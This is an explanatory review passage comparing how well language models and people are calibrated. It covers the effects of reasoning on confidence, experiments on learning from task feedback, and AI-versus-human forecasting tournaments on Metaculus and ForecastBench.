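| Task | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
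| Logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

On logic puzzles, Claude's AUROC also fell, from 0.77 to 0.70. On trivia, which requires little reasoning, calibration barely changed. The second prompt also presented the answer as the model's own, which tends to raise confidence regardless of the quality of the reasoning, so the change cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

Despite its title, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well a model guesses scientists' confidence, not how well it judges its own. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and guessed whether scientists had marked each one as low, medium, high or very high confidence. Its ratings were on average 6% too high with no reasoning and 21% too high with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens.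 Its overestimates of how hazardous various substances are to health also grew with reasoning.

So with more reasoning, Gemini overstated the certainty that scientists had expressed. A model that makes this error can still accurately estimate the probability that its own guess is right, but Lacombe and colleagues never asked for that probability. Accuracy also didn't fall steadily as reasoning increased. The share of correct labels rose from 42% to 45% with a little reasoning, fell to 36% at 768 tokens and returned to 42% at the maximum budget.

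Long reasoning can also be a sign that a question is hard. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that longer chains of reasoning were associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. That comparison did not set the length of reasoning, and harder questions probably led to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. The lower confidence suggests that the model's estimates partly reflected this difficulty.

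### Learning from failure

Feedback on a model's own attempts is different from reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, by Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut, tested such feedback in December 2025 as part of three experiments on programming tasks.

In the first, models read 1,140 short Python tasks and estimated the probability that they would solve each one, without reasoning or attempting the task. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

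In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. Half of the tasks were within the model's ability, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. The model could see all its earlier decisions and results, and the researchers warned it in the instructions that a failure was a sign of overconfidence. They ran 512 of these sequences.

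Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to earn much more. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth one. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it is larger.

The successful models mostly learned to be more cautious. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve, and its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate did. Declining offers at random would not have raised its profit, because it would still have failed half of the tasks it accepted. It must already have had some ability to tell which tasks it could do, and the failures led it to act on that ability. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so the bad decisions came mainly from inaccurate probabilities.

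No model brought its average prediction down to 50%, but eight results are not much to learn from. Suppose a model starts out expecting to solve 80% of tasks, and holds that belief as firmly as if it had already solved 8 out of 10. It then accepts eight offers and succeeds at four. Its estimate should become

(8 + 4) ÷ (10 + 8) ≈ 67%

A sensible learner could therefore remain overconfident after nine offers, but its confidence should change, and GPT-4.1's barely did. The feedback was also uneven, because a model that declined an offer was not told whether it would have succeeded.

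For most of the models, the researchers used only tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed. A model could therefore do well by estimating how hard each task is for models in general, without any information about its own strengths.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software repairs. They could run up to 70 commands per task, and after each one they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the task, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. But it also rose gradually on the tasks they went on to fail, and their AUROC ended up lower than it started.

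Looking back at their finished work helped several Sonnet models tell their successes from their failures. Across all ten models, though, only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off were significantly better at this after submitting their work than after their first command. The four models that reasoned were no better than the others, and some were worse. No people did these tasks. Doing the quizzes by Cash and colleagues tended to improve people's estimates of their scores more than chatbots', but those quizzes were far shorter than these tasks.

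### What a fair test of feedback would need

The studies of feedback in people and in models are too different to compare. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants received feedback on up to 2,200 judgements, while the models were given at most eight results. The participants also retained what they had learned between sessions. A model usually loses the record of its failures when the conversation ends, unless software copies it into the next prompt or developers train the model on it. Copying the record is like letting a person keep notes. Further training changes the model itself, and its only close human equivalent is more practice.

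A fair test would give people and models the same questions, the same number of results and the same written record of their past confidence and accuracy. If the aim were to improve intuition, both would have to answer immediately. They would learn the outcome of every question, including any they declined to answer, so that cautious judges got as much feedback as bold ones. Separate groups would practise without feedback, to show how much of any improvement came from practice alone.

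The researchers would then test the people and the models in a new session, with and without the record, on similar questions and on an unfamiliar subject. They would need to report overconfidence and discrimination separately, since feedback can fix overconfidence without improving discrimination. They would also need to test several different models, not just many runs of one.

Any outside correction would also have to be available to both models and people. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of each model's answers to work out how much wider its ranges should be, then widened the remaining ranges by that amount. Most of the adjusted ranges contained the truth close to 95% of the time, although the models themselves had not changed. The same calculation would work on people's ranges.

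## Who is better calibrated about future events?

Questions about the future are a useful test because nobody knows the answers when they are asked. A model may have memorized who won a past election, but not next month's inflation rate. Researchers can also compare models with people who have good forecasting records. Metaculus, a forecasting website, pays some of its most successful users, known as Pros, to compete against AI.

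However, these contests mostly measure deliberate judgement rather than intuition. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes an early 2026 tournament in which the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Metaculus' own bots, which are built on language models, generally searched the internet, wrote out their reasoning, made five forecasts and submitted a combined one.

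### Equal scores, unequal calibration

A forecast gives the probability that something will happen, so 20% for "yes" means 80% confidence in "no". An overconfident forecaster's calibration curve is therefore above the diagonal on the left, where events they think unlikely happen more often than they predict, and below it on the right. A curve below the diagonal everywhere shows a bias towards "yes".

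The Brier score for forecasts splits into the same three parts as for quiz answers, but forecasters call the outcome variance "uncertainty" and the calibration term "reliability". Both add to the score, and resolution reduces it. Lower scores are better, so a lower reliability term means better calibration.

Suppose 40 of 100 events happen, which makes the uncertainty 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Forecaster D says 40% every time. Forecaster E says 80% for 50 events, of which 30 happen, and 40% for the other 50, of which 10 happen.

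| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| E | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| E, with forecasts lowered by 20 points | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

D and E would tie in a tournament. D is perfectly calibrated and E's forecasts are all 20 points too high, but E is better at telling which events will happen. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) makes the same point about real models, which can have low calibration error without forecasting accurately.

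To compare teams, Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which also combines calibration and discrimination. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability). If it doesn't, the formula uses each side's probability of "no". When the bots say 60% and the Pros say 70%, the bots lose 15 points if the event happens and gain 29 if it doesn't.

### How good are human forecasters?

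Ordinary people can be well calibrated as a group. The football forecasters in the study by Cash and colleagues expected to get 59% right and got 61%. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) gives them a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on its benchmark, ForecastBench. The best model at the time scored 0.101, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research. The median forecaster from the general public had fallen from second place to 22nd in about a year.

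The most useful comparison of calibration is in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024), which plots curves for Pros and bots on the same 113 questions from the third quarter of 2024. It takes the median forecasts of ten Pros and of nine leading bots, and sorts each team's forecasts into fifths. The Pros' lowest fifth had a typical forecast of 2%, and none of those events happened. Their highest fifth had a typical forecast of 83%, and 72% of those events happened.

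Each fifth has only about 23 questions, so luck would typically move the share by about 8 points, and the Pros may have been better calibrated than the 11-point gap suggests. But these figures are for the team's median forecasts, which cancel some individual errors, so a typical Pro forecasting alone could be worse calibrated.

### GPT-4 without the news

An early test, *Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023), gave GPT-4 the text of 5,000 questions from Manifold, a prediction-market site, and asked for a probability for each. This came closer to testing intuition because GPT-4 had no news to read and gave one forecast per question.

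It was overconfident in both directions. Events it gave a 20% chance of happening occurred about 35–40% of the time, and those it gave an 80% chance occurred about 60–75% of the time. One reader estimated from the graphs that its Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%.

GPT-4 was well calibrated on sports but very badly calibrated on personal questions, such as whether the person asking would have taken a charitable-giving pledge by 1 July. No outsider could know that, but a well-calibrated forecaster would still have given probabilities near the usual success rate for such questions. The set also included joke and test questions, which dynomight later thought should perhaps have been left out. GPT-4 might also have learned about some of the events in later training, though that would presumably have made it look better.

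*Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* describes GPT-4's entry in a Metaculus forecasting tournament from July to October 2023. On 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 had an average Brier score of 0.20 (lower is better), compared with 0.07 for the median forecast of the human crowd. GPT-4 did not do significantly better than a forecaster who always said 50%.

### Bots that expected too much to happen

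A year later, the bots in Liptay's comparison had access to news but showed a different bias. Their calibration curve was noticeably below the diagonal, meaning they expected too many events to happen.

| Forecaster | Forecast | How often the event happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, 2023 | 20% | 35–40% |
| GPT-4 alone, 2023 | 80% | 60–75% |
| Bot team, 2024 | 29% | 12% |
| Pro team, 2024 | 2% | 0% |
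| Pro team, 2024 | 83% | 72% |

The Pros were also better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. Their forecasts averaged 36 points higher for events that happened, compared with a 21-point gap for the bots. The Pros more often gave forecasts below 2% or above 90%, so their advantage did not come from caution.

Liptay also checked whether forecasts were consistent with one another. The chance that the cryptocurrency market would be worth more than $1.5 trillion should equal the chance that it would be worth between $1.5 and $2 trillion plus the chance that it would be worth more than $2 trillion. On questions like this, the Pros' probabilities for the two parts added up to 1.02 times their probability for the whole on average, and the bots' added up to 1.24 times. At that ratio, if the bots gave the whole a 50% chance, their probabilities for the parts would add up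 to 62%, so at least one of the three had to be wrong.

A general bias towards "yes" is easier to fix. A common correction, Platt scaling, uses past results to choose a and b in

log-odds of new forecast = a + b × log-odds of old forecast

where the log-odds of p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). With b = 1 and a = −0.54, a forecast of 30% becomes 20% and one of 70% becomes 58%. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average.

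Such corrections can also make a comparison unfair. The same review describes a system by Phan and others that scored 0.0999 on 177 past questions, slightly worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling improved the system's score to 0.0934, better than the crowd's, but nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts.

### An expert lead that depends on the average

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models summaries of up to 30 news articles per question and combined five forecasts from each. On 334 Metaculus questions, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored best among the models, with a Brier score of 0.135. Lu reports that expert forecasters scored far better, at 0.0225.

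However, that figure is a median, so it doesn't reflect how bad the worst misses were. It is the square of 0.15, which means the experts' forecast on a typical question was 15 percentage points from the outcome. Their mean score, which is the usual Brier score, was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered. That is no better than o3's score, although the two sets of questions differ. On a smaller set, for which Lu collected the news before the outcomes were known, the experts averaged 0.122 on 41 questions and o3-pro scored 0.131 on 130. Neither comparison clearly favors the experts or the models.

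The models were fairly well calibrated on events they gave less than a 10% chance, but typically overconfident about likely ones. Events that Qwen3-32B forecast as nearly certain happened about half the time. GPT-4.1's forecasts were close to calibrated up to about 70% and overconfident above that.

The direction of the error also depended on the prompt. When Lu asked for a fictional conversation between two famous forecasters about the outcome, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became underconfident, giving a 50% chance to events that happened about 80% of the time. A calibration curve measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

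### A tie with the Pros in 2026

Bots have since closed most of the gap in accuracy. The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the Pros, where zero is a tie. The results up to spring 2026 are from Metaculus, and the last is from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The final interval is an estimate based on the p-value Wilson reports.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
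|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 (May to August) | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

Liptay illustrates the size of these gaps with events that each have a true chance of 50%. A forecaster who randomly says 28% or 72% will score about 11 points worse than one who always says 50%. By the same calculation, one who randomly says 46% or 54% will score about 0.26 points worse. The summer result is a statistical tie, but the interval is wide enough that either team could be several points better.

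The average also doesn't show how results varied between questions. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though there were too few of each type to draw firm conclusions.

The tie was between ten Pros and ten bots that had done best on other questions. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored 12 points worse than the Pros. Individual Pros still held the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together. The Pros may also have had help from AI, since *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that they use language models.

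AI systems also did well in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was in first place, people were second and third, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters.

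Cup rankings are hard to interpret, though, because they reward forecasting on many questions. In the spring Cup, a Metaculus bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but also 33rd among the 54 who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions.

The leading systems are usually specialized products that combine models with search and other software. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people, but we can't tell from the Cup or the tied team scores which side is better calibrated.

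### Borrowing the market's calibration

ForecastBench results suggest a similar tie. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had projected parity for November.

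But the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, on different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that this makes the comparison an extrapolation rather than a head-to-head test. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it owns the Superforecaster trademark, but the institute lists the same limitation and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

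A more important objection for calibration is that entrants receive the current market price for each market question, and that price already reflects many people's judgement. A model that copied a well-calibrated market would have an excellent calibration curve without any judgement of its own. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than the price they were given. None had reliably beaten it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

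### Can models forecast from memory?

ForecastBench also has a leaderboard for models that forecast without news, extra software or combined forecasts. Their forecasts are closer to intuition, although some models write out their reasoning. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that these models' Brier scores on market questions have been improving by 0.036 a year, but that figure doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better calibration.

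The same review gives a reason to distrust forecasts made from memory. A system called AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.100 on 64 live questions when it could search, and its score on live questions was 3.6 times worse without search. If both figures come from the same test, it scored about 0.36 without search, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. To score that badly, it must have made confident, wrong forecasts on many questions where it should have stayed closer to 50%.

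Metaculus got a less discouraging result in spring 2026, when it ran DeepSeek-R1 with several search tools and with no search. The version using AskNews, a news service, scored higher than the version without search, but their confidence intervals overlapped. Metaculus's standard prompt may have helped the version without search, because it includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, which is sensible advice for a forecaster who hasn't seen the news.

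Even the bot without search reasoned before it answered, and reasoning seems to improve forecasts. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots in which one reasoned more than the other, and the one that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. With GPT-5.1, the average score was 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 with less. Models' quick forecasts are therefore probably less accurate than their tournament results suggest.
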